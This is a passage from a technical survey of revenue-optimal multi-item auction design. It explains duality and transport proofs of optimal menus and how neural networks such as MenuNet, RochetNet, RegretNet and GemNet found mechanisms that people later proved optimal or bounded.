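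The positive and negative weights have the same average value for the first item, exactly 6. The positive weight can therefore spread sideways until each column has the right amount, and then move down. Spreading it sideways doesn't change ∫u dμ in this region because u is linear there. With a different chance of getting the first item, the regions would have different shapes and the two averages would generally differ.

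Daskalakis and colleagues turn this kind of reasoning into a test for any menu with finitely many offers. The menu is optimal for an additive buyer if and only if, for each offer, the positive weight in the region of buyers who choose it can cancel the negative weight there using only moves allowed for that offer. Weight may always spread out if its average stays the same. It may also move to higher values of an item that the offer never includes, and to lower values of an item that the offer always includes. If the offer includes an item with a probability strictly between 0 and 1, spreading is the only way to move weight in that item's value.

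The test can also show that a menu is not optimal. For two items with values uniform on [0,1], selling only the bundle at its best price of 0.816 is not optimal, even though the weights sum to zero both among the buyers who buy and among those who don't. The buyers who value the first item at 1 and the second below 0.1 have a positive weight of 0.1. That weight can move only left or down within the buying region, where it reaches negative weight of just 0.07. Spreading cannot close the gap, since it would push some of the weight even lower. The optimal menu offers these buyers the first item by itself.

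### The version for a unit-demand buyer

*Optimal Auctions with Restricted Allocations* (Kash and Frongillo, 2016) extended strong duality to sellers who may use only certain allocations. A unit-demand buyer fits because the probabilities in an offer must add up to at most 1. The transformed measure stays the same, since it depends only on the distribution of values, but the transport cost changes. Because the slopes of u now add up to at most 1, the cost of moving a unit of weight from x to y is only the largest fall in any single value, or zero if no value falls.

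A utility function u is optimal exactly when there is a transport plan γ that meets three conditions. The plan picks up weight γ₁ and puts down weight γ₂.

1. The difference γ₁ − γ₂ convexly dominates μ, so free moves can turn μ into weight that the plan cancels completely.
2. The free moves do not change the total: ∫u d(γ₁ − γ₂) = ∫u dμ.
3. Wherever the plan moves weight from x to y, u(x) − u(y) equals the cost of the move.

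Dominance alone makes the plan's cost an upper bound on revenue, and the other two conditions make that bound equal to revenue. These conditions mean that, without adding to the cost, weight may rise only where u is flat and spread only where u is linear. Every move that adds to the cost must follow the steepest allowed slope.

Kash and Frongillo test dominance only against utility functions that the seller's restrictions permit. Testing fewer functions allows more moves, so the bound can be lower. For a seller who must always hand over exactly one of two items with uniform values on [0,1], they prove that the best mechanism offers the second item for free and the first for 1/3. In another example, which bans lotteries, an additive buyer has exponentially distributed values that average 1/2 for the first item and 1 for the second. With lotteries, the seller would charge about 1.232 for both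 items, or 1 for the first item and a 50% chance of the second. Without them, the best prices are about 1.229 for both or 0.929 for the first alone.

*Bundling Complements* (2026) uses the same technique for items that are worth more together than separately. It also tests dominance only against feasible utility functions.

### The weights for n uniform values

Hashimoto and colleagues used Kash and Frongillo's conditions to find exactly when a common price is optimal for n independent values uniform on [c, c + 1]. The possible values form a cube, and the transformed measure consists of:

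- a weight of +1 at the corner where every value is c;
- a weight of −(n + 1) spread evenly through the cube;
- a weight of c + 1 spread evenly over each of the n upper faces, where one value is c + 1;
- a weight of −c spread evenly over each of the n lower faces, where one value is c.

The total is 1 − (n + 1) + n(c + 1) − nc = 0. With two items and c = 1, for example, the corner has +1, the square has −3, the two upper edges have +2 each and the two lower edges have −1 each.

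Let p be the best common price. Nobody buys in the small cube where all values are below p. Its total weight is

1 − (n + 1)(p − c)ⁿ − nc(p − c)ⁿ⁻¹.

This expression is also the derivative of revenue with respect to the price, so it is zero at the best price. Kash and Frongillo show more generally that in an optimal mechanism, the weight in the region of each offer must be zero, because otherwise a small change in that offer's price would raise revenue.

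All the positive weight in the small cube is at its lowest corner, and u is zero throughout the cube. The positive weight can therefore move up to cancel the negative weight, wherever it lies in the cube, without adding to the dual objective.

### The pushed measure

By symmetry, we only need to consider the buyers who like item 1 best and value it above p. Their positive weight lies on the face where item 1 is worth c + 1, with uniform density c + 1. This weight has to move down to cancel the negative weight below.

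These buyers pay p for item 1, so u falls only when their value for item 1 falls. For u to fall by the full cost of a move, no other value can fall by more than the value for item 1 does. The simplest such move lowers every value by the same amount, along a diagonal.

Hashimoto and colleagues therefore run the process in reverse, pushing all the negative weight up along the diagonals until it reaches the face. The resulting pushed measure gives the positive weight each point on the face must have if all the transport follows diagonals.

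Consider a point on the face, and let m be the lowest of its values. The diagonal down from this point ends in one of two ways:

- If m is below 2c + 1 − p, some value falls to c before item 1's value falls to p. The diagonal then passes through interior weight of (n + 1)(m − c) and ends on a lower face, which adds c. The pushed density is (n + 1)(m − c) + c.
- If m is above 2c + 1 − p, item 1's value reaches p first. The diagonal has length c + 1 − p in each value and never reaches a lower face. The pushed density is (n + 1)(c + 1 − p).

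The positive weight on the face has density c + 1, so at low m there is more than the diagonals need. As m rises, the pushed density overtakes it and then, at 2c + 1 − p, drops by c. The proof depends on where it lands. If

(n + 1)(c + 1 − p) ≥ c + 1,

then every surplus is at a low m and every shortage at a higher one. The total surplus equals the total shortage, so the extra positive weight can move up along the face to where it is needed. These moves are free and leave ∫u dμ unchanged, because the buyer's best value is c + 1 everywhere on the face and u is therefore constant there. The weight then travels down the diagonals at a cost that exactly equals the change in u. All three of Kash and Frongillo's conditions hold, which proves that the common price is optimal.

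With two items, the face is a line, and the surplus can clearly move up to fill the shortage. With more items, the face has several dimensions, and weight can move only to points where no value is lower. Hashimoto and colleagues prove by induction on the number of items that the surplus can still fill the shortage under this restriction. They put the values in descending order and sum the surplus over the lowest value. The result has one fewer dimension and the same pattern, with surpluses at low values and shortages at high ones.

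### Two items at three values of c

With two items, the upper face for item 1 is an edge along which the value of item 2 runs from c to c + 1. The condition becomes 3(c + 1 − p) ≥ c + 1:

| | c = 0.5 | c = 1 | c = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best common price p | 0.934 | 1.333 | 1.764 |
| Positive density on the edge, c + 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Pushed density at the bottom of the edge | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
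| Value of item 2 where the pushed density drops | 1.066 | 1.667 | 2.236 |
| Pushed density just before the drop | 2.20 | 3 | 3.71 |
| Pushed density after the drop, 3(c + 1 − p) | 1.70 | 2 | 2.21 |
| Is the common price optimal? | yes | yes, just | no |

At c = 0.5, the pushed density is below 1.5 where item 2 is worth less than 0.833 and above 1.5 elsewhere. At c = 1, the pushed density after the drop exactly equals the positive density. At c = 1.5, some of the positive weight at the top of the edge can't be matched with negative weight, because the positive weight where item 2 is worth more than 2.236 is 0.659 and the diagonals below hold only 0.583 of negative weight.

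### Why no other plan can work

This leftover weight shows that the diagonal plan fails at c = 1.5. To prove that the common price is not optimal, Hashimoto and colleagues have to rule out every other plan too. They suppose that some plan meets all the conditions and derive a contradiction.

Free moves must leave ∫u dμ unchanged, so the positive weight on the upper faces stays on those faces until the paid moves begin. The requirement on paid moves then allows weight at a given point on the edge to reach only buyers whose diagonals meet the edge at that point or higher. So under any plan, the weight at the top of the edge can reach no more negative weight than it can along the diagonals.

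A plan might still work if it first spread the positive weight so that some of it moved down the edge, or if it rearranged the negative weight. To rule out both, Hashimoto and colleagues use a test function v that is zero on the edge up to the point where the pushed density drops, then rises linearly. Since v is convex and never decreases, free moves can't reduce its integral over the positive weight. The limit on paid moves implies that the integral after the free moves is at most the integral of v over the pushed measure. At the top of the edge, where v is positive, the pushed measure has a lower density than the original positive weight, so its integral is smaller. The integral after the free moves would therefore have to be both at least as large as the original and smaller than it, so no plan exists.

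To account for rearranged negative weight, the proof extends v from the edge down the diagonals. The extended function is not convex, so convex dominance doesn't apply to it directly. The proof therefore adds a large multiple of u, which makes the function convex in the region where buyers buy. This doesn't affect the argument, because the conditions already require the integral of u over the negative weight to stay the same.

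For two items, one can derive a better mechanism from the proof, although the proof does not construct one itself. The steps are to extend v down the diagonals, add 2u, halve the result and replace negative values with zero. This gives the utility function of a menu that offers either item for p or a coin toss between them for (c + p)/2. At c = 1.5, these prices are 1.764 and 1.632, and the menu earns 1.647, compared with 1.641 for the common price alone. Increasing the price of a single item to 1.812 and that of the coin toss to 1.645, so that they differ by 1/6 as in Pavlov's menu for c = 2, raises revenue to 1.650.

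### How the threshold grows

As c rises, the best common price rises faster than n(c + 1)/(n + 1), the highest price that satisfies the condition. Once the condition fails, it therefore fails for every higher c. So for each number of items there is a single threshold c*, and the common price is optimal exactly when c is at most c*. The threshold is the only solution between 0 and n of

(n + 1)ⁿ − (n − c)ⁿ − n²(c + 1)(n − c)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.

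For two items, this reduces to 3c² − 3 = 0, so the threshold is 1. For three items, it is (11 − √33)/4. Hashimoto and colleagues prove that the threshold always rises with n and is greater than (ln n)/3, so it grows without bound:

| Items | Threshold c* | Proved lower bound, (ln n)/3 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 1.31 | 0.37 |
| 4 | 1.57 | 0.46 |
| 10 | 2.54 | 0.77 |
| 100 | 5.37 | 1.54 |

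The lower bound is far from tight, but it is enough to prove that for any c, a common price is optimal once there are enough items.

The economic reason is that a unit-demand buyer with many items to choose from almost certainly values one of them at close to c + 1. The seller therefore knows roughly what the buyer will pay and can capture most of it with one high price. In the condition, the gap between the best price and c + 1 shrinks as n grows, but more slowly than the factor n + 1 grows. At c = 1, the left-hand side is 2 for two items, 2.18 for three, 3.02 for ten and 5.24 for a hundred, while the right-hand side is always 2.

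For an additive buyer, selling only the bundle eventually stops being optimal as items are added, and the proof is a short count of weights. Suppose the bundle's price is at most nc + 1. Then the only positive weight among the buyers who don't buy is the 1 at the lowest corner. The negative weight in their region is at most

(n + 1)/n! + nc/(n − 1)!.

With c = 1 and four items, this is 0.875, so the weights cannot sum to zero and the price cannot be optimal. A bundle price above nc + 1 isn't optimal either, because it turns away some buyers who value one item at c + 1 and the others at little more than c, and the seller could profitably offer them that one item at a price just below c + 1. Selling only the bundle is therefore not optimal for four items at c = 1, or for any larger number, since the negative weight shrinks as n grows.

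### What the theorist still has to supply

Strong duality guarantees that an optimal mechanism has a matching dual solution, but not that anyone can find it. Kash and Frongillo present their theorem as a way to certify a candidate mechanism. A theorist who starts without a candidate must guess how to rearrange the weights and then find the best transport plan. Chen and Gui write that there is "no general recipe available" for these steps when there are many items.

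Neural networks have so far helped with only part of this work. Hashimoto and colleagues computed dual functions numerically for the simpler bound, but they report no such computation for the transport plan behind the threshold theorem. The key idea in that plan, pushing the negative weight along diagonals, came from studying which moves the conditions allow.

For two additive items, Daskalakis and colleagues give a procedure for finding the menu. It moves down from each point on the top edge of the square until the weight passed sums to zero, and does the same moving left from the right edge. The stopping points form two curves. The procedure then draws a 45-degree line so that the region below the line and both curves has zero total weight. That region contains the buyers who get nothing, and its boundary determines the menu. With two uniform values on [0,1], the top edge has density 1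 and the interior −3, so the weight in each column sums to zero after a distance of 1/3. This gives the single-item price of 2/3, and placing the line gives the bundle price of 0.862. The procedure also works for some menus with infinitely many offers. The theorist still has to check a dominance condition among the buyers who get both items.

Proofs with more items tend to get stuck on checking dominance. On a line, this only requires comparing running totals. In higher dimensions, weight might have to move in far more directions, and Daskalakis and colleagues describe the task as significantly harder. To prove that selling only the bundle is optimal for an additive buyer when c is large enough, they divide part of the cube into 2(n! + 1) regions, which is 14 for three items and 242 for five, and match them in pairs. They do not try to work out how large c must be. Hashimoto and colleagues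 avoid the difficulty of checking dominance in higher dimensions because their surplus depends only on the lowest value, a pattern that relies on identical uniform distributions.

A mechanism can also be optimal even when a particular transport plan fails to prove it. For the earlier example of a bundle worth k times the sum of the two items' separate values, Kash and Frongillo conclude that selling only the bundle is optimal if and only if k is above about 1.24, whereas Chen and Gui estimate the cutoff at about 1.17 from simulations. Kash and Frongillo got their figure by numerically checking one plan, which carries weight inwards from the edges of the square without spreading it first. If the weight can first spread along the edges, a valid plan already exists at k = 1.22. The 1.24 cutoff therefore seems to result from the choice of plan. Proving an "only if" requires a test function like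 v that rules out every plan at once.

New constraints can require a new duality theorem. *Targeting Without Transfers* (2026) studies a problem in which the designer cannot use payments. Existing strong duality results do not cover one of the problem's constraints, so the paper must prove a new result before characterising the optimal mechanism. Even for the original problem, Daskalakis and colleagues knew of no extension of their strong duality theorem to values without an upper limit. They could still prove particular mechanisms optimal in such cases, including one for two exponentially distributed values, because a matching upper bound is enough to prove optimality.

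## Other optimal mechanisms found by networks and then proved

Before Hashimoto and colleagues proved their unit-demand theorems, two other groups had used networks to find mechanisms for an additive buyer and two items, then proved them optimal. Shen, Tang and Zuo did this first, in *Computer-aided mechanism design* (2018), which they published a year later as *Automated Mechanism Design via Neural Networks*. Dütting and colleagues did it next, using RochetNet.

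### A menu network and a buyer network

Shen and colleagues' system, which later papers call MenuNet, has two parts. The mechanism network, the only part that is trained, outputs a menu. The menu doesn't depend on who is buying, so this network's only input is the number 1. The buyer network takes the menu and computes which offer each possible buyer would choose. For a rational buyer, it subtracts the price from the value of every offer and applies a sharp softmax.

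MenuNet, like RochetNet, produces a truthful menu, but it is trained differently. RochetNet draws new random buyers at every step, while MenuNet places a grid over the possible values, with 100 points per unit, and weights the payment at each point by that point's probability. With two values between 0 and 1, the grid has 10,000 buyer types. MenuNet also keeps probabilities valid with a sigmoid, an S-shaped function whose output lies strictly between 0 and 1, instead of resetting those that fall outside that range.

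The grid distorts the problem slightly, so Shen and colleagues measure each finished menu on the original continuous distribution. For two uniform items, the menu earns 0.5491989, and the optimum is 0.5492010. Training took under five minutes on a laptop with 200 grid points per unit, while a linear program for the same problem took 51 minutes with only 30 points per unit.

A separate buyer network also lets the user replace the rational buyer with another model, such as a network trained on records of real choices, though the theorems do not rely on this.

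### Values spread over a triangle

In the first problem, the buyer's two values are uniformly distributed over the triangle

v₁/c + v₂ ≤ 1, with v₁ and v₂ at least 0 and c at least 1.

The first item is worth up to c and the second up to 1, but a buyer who values one highly can't also value the other highly. Haghpanah and Hartline had already solved the case c = 1.

Shen and colleagues plotted MenuNet's menus for c = 1.25 and c = 2. The first menu offers only the bundle, and the second adds a lottery. From these results they worked out the optimal menu for every c:

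- If c is at most 4/3, offer only the bundle, at √(c/3).
- If c is above 4/3, offer the bundle at 2c/3 − √(c(c − 1))/3, or the second item plus a 1/c chance of the first for 2/3.

| c | Chance of the first item in the lottery | Bundle price | Optimal revenue | Best revenue from the bundle alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no lottery | 0.577 | 0.385 | 0.385 |
| 4/3 | no lottery | 0.667 | 0.444 | 0.444 |
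| 2 | 1/2 | 0.862 | 0.549 | 0.544 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 1.184 | 0.700 | 0.667 |
| 5 | 1/5 | 1.843 | 0.998 | 0.926 |

The introductions of both versions of the paper have a plus sign in the second bundle price where the theorem correctly has a minus. With a plus, the bundle would cost 1.805 at c = 2, nobody would buy it, and the menu would earn only 0.370.

The prices 0.667 and 0.862 at c = 2 also appeared in the earlier example with two uniform items, and a change of variables connects the two problems. Let x be the higher of two uniform values and y the lower, and set v₁ = 2y and v₂ = x − y. Then (v₁, v₂) is uniform on the triangle with c = 2. The bundle is worth v₁ + v₂ = x + y, and the lottery is worth v₁/2 + v₂ = x, the value of the better item. The old menu therefore earns the same revenue in the new problem. It could still have failed to be optimal, because the new problem allows offers that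 the old one doesn't. For example, the first item alone is worth 2y, as much as two copies of the less valuable item in the old problem, where the seller has only one.

### How the proof fixes the prices

Shen and colleagues prove the result with the transport bound from *Mechanism Design via Optimal Transport*, a 2013 paper that Daskalakis and colleagues wrote before their strong duality theorem. The bound leaves out convexity, so it could have been above the optimal revenue, but here it equals the menu's revenue.

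The transformed measure has a weight of +1 at the corner where both values are zero, −3 spread evenly over the triangle, and +2 spread evenly along the sloping edge. These weights are enough to derive the menu. In each narrow vertical strip of buyers who take the lottery, the positive weight at the top has to move straight down, and it cancels the negative weight below if the strip has height 1/3. Every strip has this height if the lottery region's lower boundary is the sloping edge shifted down by 1/3. Offering the second item plus a 1/c chance of the first, at a price of 2/3, produces this boundary. The buyers who get nothing must have a total weight of zero, which fixes the bundle price.

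The cutoff at c = 4/3 also follows. Suppose the seller offers only the bundle, at a price of √(c/3). Buyers who place almost no value on the first item then form a strip of height 1 − √(c/3). If that height is less than 1/3, which happens exactly when c is above 4/3, the strip has more positive weight than negative. The excess cannot be moved out of the strip, because weight in the bundle region can move only down or to the left.

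The hard part is the region of buyers who take the bundle when c is above 4/3, since its vertical strips do not balance one by one. Shen and colleagues instead cut the region into slanted slices. Through each point on the sloping edge they draw a line, either vertical or rising to the right, that leaves equal positive and negative weight on one side. They prove that no two of these lines cross inside the region. Each thin slice between neighbouring lines therefore balances, and its positive weight can cancel the negative weight by moving only down and to the left. Adding up the costs gives

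(2/27)(4 + c + √(c(c − 1))),

which is also the menu's revenue. They write out the proof only for c above 4/3 and leave the easier case, which they say yields to the same trick, to the reader.

### The best menu with three entries

The second theorem is again about two items with values uniform on [0,1], but with the menu limited to three entries, including the option of taking nothing. A user can impose this limit on MenuNet by giving it fewer outputs.

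The network produced a lopsided menu even though the items are identical. Shen and colleagues proved that the best menu sells the first item for 2/3 or the bundle for 5/6. The first item alone goes to 1/18 of buyers and the bundle to 11/18, so revenue is

(1/18)(2/3) + (11/18)(5/6) = 59/108,

or about 0.5463. Swapping the two items gives an equally good menu, and there are no others. If the seller must treat the items alike, a third entry is useless, and the best menu is the bundle alone for 0.5443.

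A dual solution can't prove this theorem because it would bound the revenue of every menu, including the four-entry one that earns 0.5492, so the bound could never be as low as 0.5463. Shen and colleagues use direct calculation instead. Two offers for two items involve six unknowns: four probabilities and two prices. Making the more expensive offer the whole bundle never lowers revenue, and a result of Pavlov's implies that the other offer can include one item for certain. This leaves three unknowns: the bundle price p, the price of the other offer, and that offer's chance of including the remaining item.

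There are then three cases, depending on which prices exceed 1. When neither does, the best revenue for a given bundle price is

−p² + 5p/3 − 4/27,

which reaches 59/108 at p = 5/6. In the other two cases, revenue is at most 14/27 (about 0.519) and 1/2.

### RochetNet's triangle

Dütting and colleagues describe their own discovery in a 2021 overview of their work. The buyer's values are again uniform on a triangle, but the second item is now worth at least 1:

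v₁/c + v₂ ≤ 2, with v₁ at least 0, v₂ at least 1 and c above 0.

Dütting and colleagues ran RochetNet for several values of c, including 0.5, 1, 3 and 5, and conjectured a menu from the results. If c is at most 1, the seller should offer only the bundle, at a price of (2 + √(1 + 3c))/3. If c is above 1, the seller should offer a choice between the bundle at 1 + c/3 and a lottery at 4/3, which gives the buyer the second item plus a 1/c chance of the first. At c = 1, the lottery becomes the bundle, and both formulas for the bundle's price give 4/3. They then proved the conjecture for every positive c, also by duality.

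At c = 3, the lottery costs 4/3 and the bundle costs 2. The bundle adds a two-thirds chance of getting the first item for an extra 2/3, so buyers prefer it to the lottery when they value that item above 1. Out of every nine buyers, four take the lottery, four take the bundle and one gets nothing. Revenue is (4/9)(4/3 + 2) = 40/27, or about 1.481. Selling only the bundle would earn at most 1.423.

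This case has a transport plan simple enough to check by hand. The weights are +1 at the corner where the values are 0 and 1, −3 spread over the triangle, −2 along the bottom edge and +4 along the sloping edge.

1. Among the buyers who get nothing, the +1 at the corner faces −1/3 inside the region and −2/3 on the bottom edge. It cancels them by moving to higher values, which is free.
2. Among the lottery buyers, every vertical strip balances. Per unit of width, there is 4/3 at the top, and below it a density of 2 over a height of 2/3. The weight moves straight down, at a total cost of 4/9.
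3. Among the bundle buyers, the weight at the top of each strip is at least enough to cancel the interior below it. The remainder drops to the bottom edge and moves left to where the edge still needs it. This costs 28/27.

The total is 40/27, the menu's revenue, so no other mechanism earns more.

### Networks' answers that still lack a proof

MenuNet also produced menus that Shen and colleagues did not prove optimal. In one problem, the two items together are worth an extra v₁v₂. The other is the triangle problem with c = 2, where they banned lotteries and found that revenue fell by only 0.14%.

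For the Straight-Jacket Auction, the conjecture of Giannakopoulos and Koutsoupias came first and the network tested it. Beyond six items, where their proof stops, RochetNet's revenue in Dütting and colleagues' runs was almost identical to the auction's:

| Items | Revenue of the Straight-Jacket Auction | RochetNet's shortfall, to six decimals |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 2.318 | none |
| 8 | 2.699 | 0.000002 |
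| 9 | 3.086 | none |
| 10 | 3.478 | 0.000059 |

The allocations and payments also essentially match. Dütting and colleagues call this strong additional evidence for the conjecture, which is fair because the search allowed lotteries and still found nothing better. But the test could miss a lottery that adds less than 0.00001 to revenue.

*Duality for Optimal Multi-Item, Multi-Bidder Auction Design* (2026) trains a network to represent the dual variables and computes revenue bounds for cases too large to handle by hand. Each bound applies to one numerical case and does not yield a formula.

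### The proved cases

Hashimoto and colleagues' theorems appear to be the only ones since 2021 in which a network suggested the mechanism and people then proved it optimal. They are also the only ones in the table that cover more than two items.

| Source | Items | Buyer | Values | What the network supplied | What people supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | 2 | additive | uniform on v₁/c + v₂ ≤ 1 | menus for single values of c | formulas for every c, the cutoff at 4/3, a transport proof |
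| Shen and colleagues | 2 | additive, at most three menu entries | uniform on [0,1] | a lopsided menu | exact prices, a proof by cases |
| Dütting and colleagues | 2 | additive | uniform on v₁/c + v₂ ≤ 2, v₂ at least 1 | menus for single values of c | formulas for every c, the cutoff at 1, a duality proof |
| Hashimoto and colleagues | any number | unit-demand | distribution functions x^a on [0,1] | a common price in two-item cases, approximate dual functions | the price formula, exact dual functions, the proof |
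| Hashimoto and colleagues | any number | unit-demand | uniform on [c, c + 1] | a common price for two items at c = 0 and three at c = 1 | the exact threshold for c, the transport plan, the proof |

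## Several bidders, where only a revenue range can be certified

All the theorems in the last table are about a single buyer. Networks have also produced good auctions for two or more bidders, but none appears to have led to a proved optimum.

A lone buyer faces one fixed menu of offers. In a DSIC auction with several bidders, each bidder's menu depends on what the others report. In a second-price auction for one item, for example, each bidder is offered the item at the highest rival bid. The menus must also be set so that the bidders' favourite offers never add up to more than one of any item. With two bidders and two items, the mechanism is a function of four values, and a plot can show only a slice of it. Because of these difficulties, researchers settle for a range between the revenue of a truthful auction and a dual upper bound, and try to narrow it.

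### Bidders with two possible values

*On Solutions for the Maximum Revenue Multi-item Auction* (Yao, 2016) gives one of the few exact answers. It covers two items and any number of additive bidders, where every value is independently either a low number or a high one.

Suppose there are two bidders and two items, and each bidder values each item at 1 or 2 with equal probability. If one bidder values both items at 1, the optimal DSIC auction offers the other bidder both items for 3. Otherwise, each item sells for 2 to a bidder who values it at 2. With probability 3/8, exactly one bidder values both items at 1 and the other pays 3, which adds 1.125 to expected revenue. With probability 9/16, neither bidder values both items at 1, and an average of 16/9 items sell for 2 each, which adds 2. In the remaining cases nothing sells. Total expected revenue is 3.125, compared with 3 from selling the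 items separately and 2.8125 from selling only the bundle.

Yao also solves the problem under Bayesian incentive compatibility, which requires only that honesty be a bidder's best policy on average over the other bidders' values, assuming they are honest too. The optimal revenue is then 3.1875, 2% more than under DSIC. Myerson's theory gives the same revenue under both conditions when there is a single item, but with several items, an upper bound on DSIC revenue may not hold for Bayesian auctions.

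Liu and colleagues extend the DSIC solution to any number of bidders and items, still with two possible values. Their auction ranks bidders by how many items they alone report as high. Each item goes to the highest-ranked bidder who reported it as high. The items that nobody reported as high either all go to the top-ranked bidder or all stay with the seller. *Hallucinating Flows for Optimal Mechanisms* (Mertzanidis and Terzoglou, 2025) solves the corresponding Bayesian problem. Such formulas are unlikely to extend much further, because Liu and colleagues prove that computing the DSIC optimum is #P-hard even for two items if the numbers of bidders and possible values can both grow.

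### RegretNet and the revenue from small lies

Dütting and colleagues designed RegretNet for several bidders. Its two networks both take every bidder's reported values as input. For each item, the allocation network outputs the probability that each bidder gets it and the probability that nobody does, using a softmax so that these add up to 1. The payment network outputs a fraction between 0 and 1 for each bidder, who pays that fraction of the reported value of their allocation. A truthful bidder therefore never pays more than the allocation is worth to them, so the auction is individually rational by construction.

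It is not truthful by construction, because a bidder's report can affect their own price in any way the networks happen to learn. Training therefore measures each bidder's regret, the most they could gain by misreporting, averaged over values:

regret = E[ max over lies (gain from the lie − gain from the truth) ].

For each sampled set of values, an inner loop uses gradient ascent to find a profitable lie. The outer loop uses the augmented Lagrangian method to raise revenue while pushing regret towards zero. For two bidders and three items, this took just over nine hours and produced an auction with less regret than the one from the linear program, which ran for 69 hours. The method also handled five bidders and ten items.

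The remaining regret is small, but it can add a surprising amount to revenue. For example, when one item is sold to one buyer whose value is uniform on [0,1], no truthful mechanism earns more than 0.25. If the buyer's chance of getting the item rises steadily from 0 at a report of 0.4 to 1 at a report of 0.6, the mechanism earns 0.2467 with truthful payments. Adding a surcharge that starts at a report of 0.41 and rises by 0.001 for every 0.01 of reported value, up to 0.019 at 0.6 and above, increases revenue to 0.2561.

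Buyers can't easily avoid the surcharge, because understating their value also lowers their chance of getting the item. The best lie is to report a value 0.02 too low, which saves 0.002 in surcharge but loses 0.001 in other gains, so no buyer can gain more than 0.001 by lying. The average regret is about 0.0002, yet revenue exceeds the truthful optimum by 0.006, about thirty times as much.

RegretNet's revenue is thus not a valid lower bound on the DSIC optimum, however small its measured regret. The measured regret may also be too low, because the inner search can miss a bidder's most profitable misreport.

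### GemNet and menus that clash

GemNet, by Wang and colleagues, keeps the menu structure of RochetNet. For each bidder, one network outputs a list of allocations and another outputs their prices, and both take only the other bidders' reports as input. Each bidder gets the best offer for their reported values. Bidders can't influence their own menus, so they can't gain by lying, provided the chosen offers are compatible.

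The bidders' choices may not be compatible. In an example from the paper, two bidders called Squirrel and Panda choose from their menus. Squirrel's best offer is the acorn, and Panda's is the acorn plus the other item. Giving each of them half the acorn would resolve the conflict but break truthfulness. Panda's report helps determine Squirrel's menu, so Panda could misreport to steer Squirrel away from the acorn and get all of it.

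Training therefore adds a penalty whenever the chosen offers allocate too much of an item. A small share of clashes remains, and GemNet removes them after training by changing prices. For a given bidder, it fixes the other bidders' reports at a grid point and considers a grid of the bidder's possible values. A mixed-integer linear program, which combines yes-or-no choices with continuous variables, then finds the smallest price changes that make the bidder prefer a compatible offer at each of these values. A solution always exists, because the program can raise every price until the bidder takes nothing.

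This guarantees compatibility only at grid points, so the program also requires the best offer to beat every other by a safety margin. Wang and colleagues limit how fast the networks' outputs can change as reports change, so that between a grid point and the edge of its cell, the gain from any offer changes by at most half the margin. Even if the best offer loses that much and another gains as much, the other can't become better. A second margin, on the allocations, keeps the chosen offers compatible as they shift slightly. The final auction is therefore exactly truthful for all values, and its revenue is a valid lower bound, apart from sampling error.

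The programs would be impractical without a nearly compatible menu to start from. For two bidders and two items, with 100 grid values per item, there are 10,000 programs, and each would have about 549,000 yes-or-no variables and take 2.7 hours to run. About two thirds are unnecessary because the learned menus already fit. The rest shrink to an average of 28 variables and take about one second each, mainly because they can keep most of the bidders' existing choices and leave out offers that no bidder wants.

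The repair can even raise revenue. In one of Yao's problems, with two bidders and values of 3 or 7, the trained menus allocated the items correctly but charged slightly wrong prices. Changing the prices raised revenue from 12.708 to the exact optimum, 12.740.

### An upper bound from weighted incentive constraints

In *Duality for Optimal Multi-Item, Multi-Bidder Auction Design*, Jiang, Parkes and Wang compute the other end of the range. They first round every value up to the next point on a grid, so each bidder has finitely many possible lists of values, called types.

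With the other bidders' reports held fixed, truthfulness means that a bidder of type t′ does not gain by reporting t, for any pair of types t′ and t. The method gives each of these constraints a nonnegative weight λ(t′, t), called a multiplier. For each constraint, it takes the bidder's utility from reporting t′ minus the utility from reporting t, multiplies this difference by the weight, and adds the result to the seller's revenue. In a truthful auction, none of the added amounts is negative, so the total is at least the revenue.

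The total contains payments, which could be arbitrarily large, so it gives a finite bound only if every payment cancels. This happens exactly when the weights satisfy flow conservation. Each type t starts with flow equal to its probability and receives λ(t′, t) from every type t′ that might imitate it. All of this flow must go either to types that t might imitate or to a sink, which represents staying out of the auction.

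Once the payments cancel, only the allocation probabilities remain, each multiplied by a virtual value. For type t and item j, this is

t_j − (1/f(t)) Σ λ(t′, t)(t′_j − t_j),

where f(t) is the probability of the type and the sum runs over the types that send flow to it. The subtracted term reflects the cost of making t's allocation attractive to imitators. For a single item, Liu and colleagues show that sending all the flow to the next lower value gives Myerson's virtual values in discrete form.

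The bound for any given flow is easy to compute. For every combination of reports, each item goes to the bidder with the highest virtual value for it, or to nobody if all are negative. The bound is the average total virtual value of the assigned items across these combinations. The lowest bound over all flows equals the optimal revenue on the grid.

### Valid bounds from a badly trained network

Jiang and colleagues have the network output how each type's flow is split, rather than the multipliers themselves, because even a tiny violation of flow conservation would leave some payment uncancelled and make the bound infinite. For each type, a softmax gives the shares of its flow that go to each other type and to the sink. These shares define an absorbing Markov chain, a random process that moves between types until it ends in the sink.

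The amounts of flow then follow from the shares. If ν is the list of starting amounts, Π the table of shares between types and μ the list of total flows out of each type, conservation requires

μ = ν + Πᵀμ.

Every type sends at least a small share to the sink, so this equation has exactly one solution, with no negative entries. Multiplying each type's total by its shares gives the multipliers, which satisfy conservation up to rounding error, whatever the network's weights are.

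Suppose one buyer's value for one item is uniform on [0,1] and is rounded up to 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. This gives a chain of four types, each with probability 0.25, that can be worked by hand. In the table, an untrained network sends half of each type's flow to the next lower value and half to the sink, while a trained network sends everything to the next lower value. The lowest type has no lower type to imitate, so all its flow goes to the sink.

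| Value | Total flow, untrained | Virtual value, untrained | Total flow, trained | Virtual value, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.250 | 1 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 0.375 | 0.625 | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.438 | 0.313 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.469 | 0.031 | 1.00 | −0.5 |
| Bound | | 0.492 | | 0.375 |

In the untrained chain, for example, the type with value 0.75 receives 0.125 from the type above. Its total flow is 0.375, and its virtual value is 0.75 − (0.125/0.25) × 0.25 = 0.625. The bound is the average of the virtual values over all four types, with negative values counted as zero. The untrained network's bound of 0.492 is too high to be useful, but it is still valid for the grid problem. The trained network's bound of 0.375 is exact, since a price of 0.5 sells to three of the four types and earns 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375.

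With several bidders, the revenue bound depends on the highest virtual value among them. If two such bidders compete for the item, both with the trained flow, the higher virtual value is 1 with probability 7/16 and 0.5 with probability 5/16, so the bound is 0.594. In larger problems, the network takes the other bidders' reports as input and can direct the flow differently depending on those reports.

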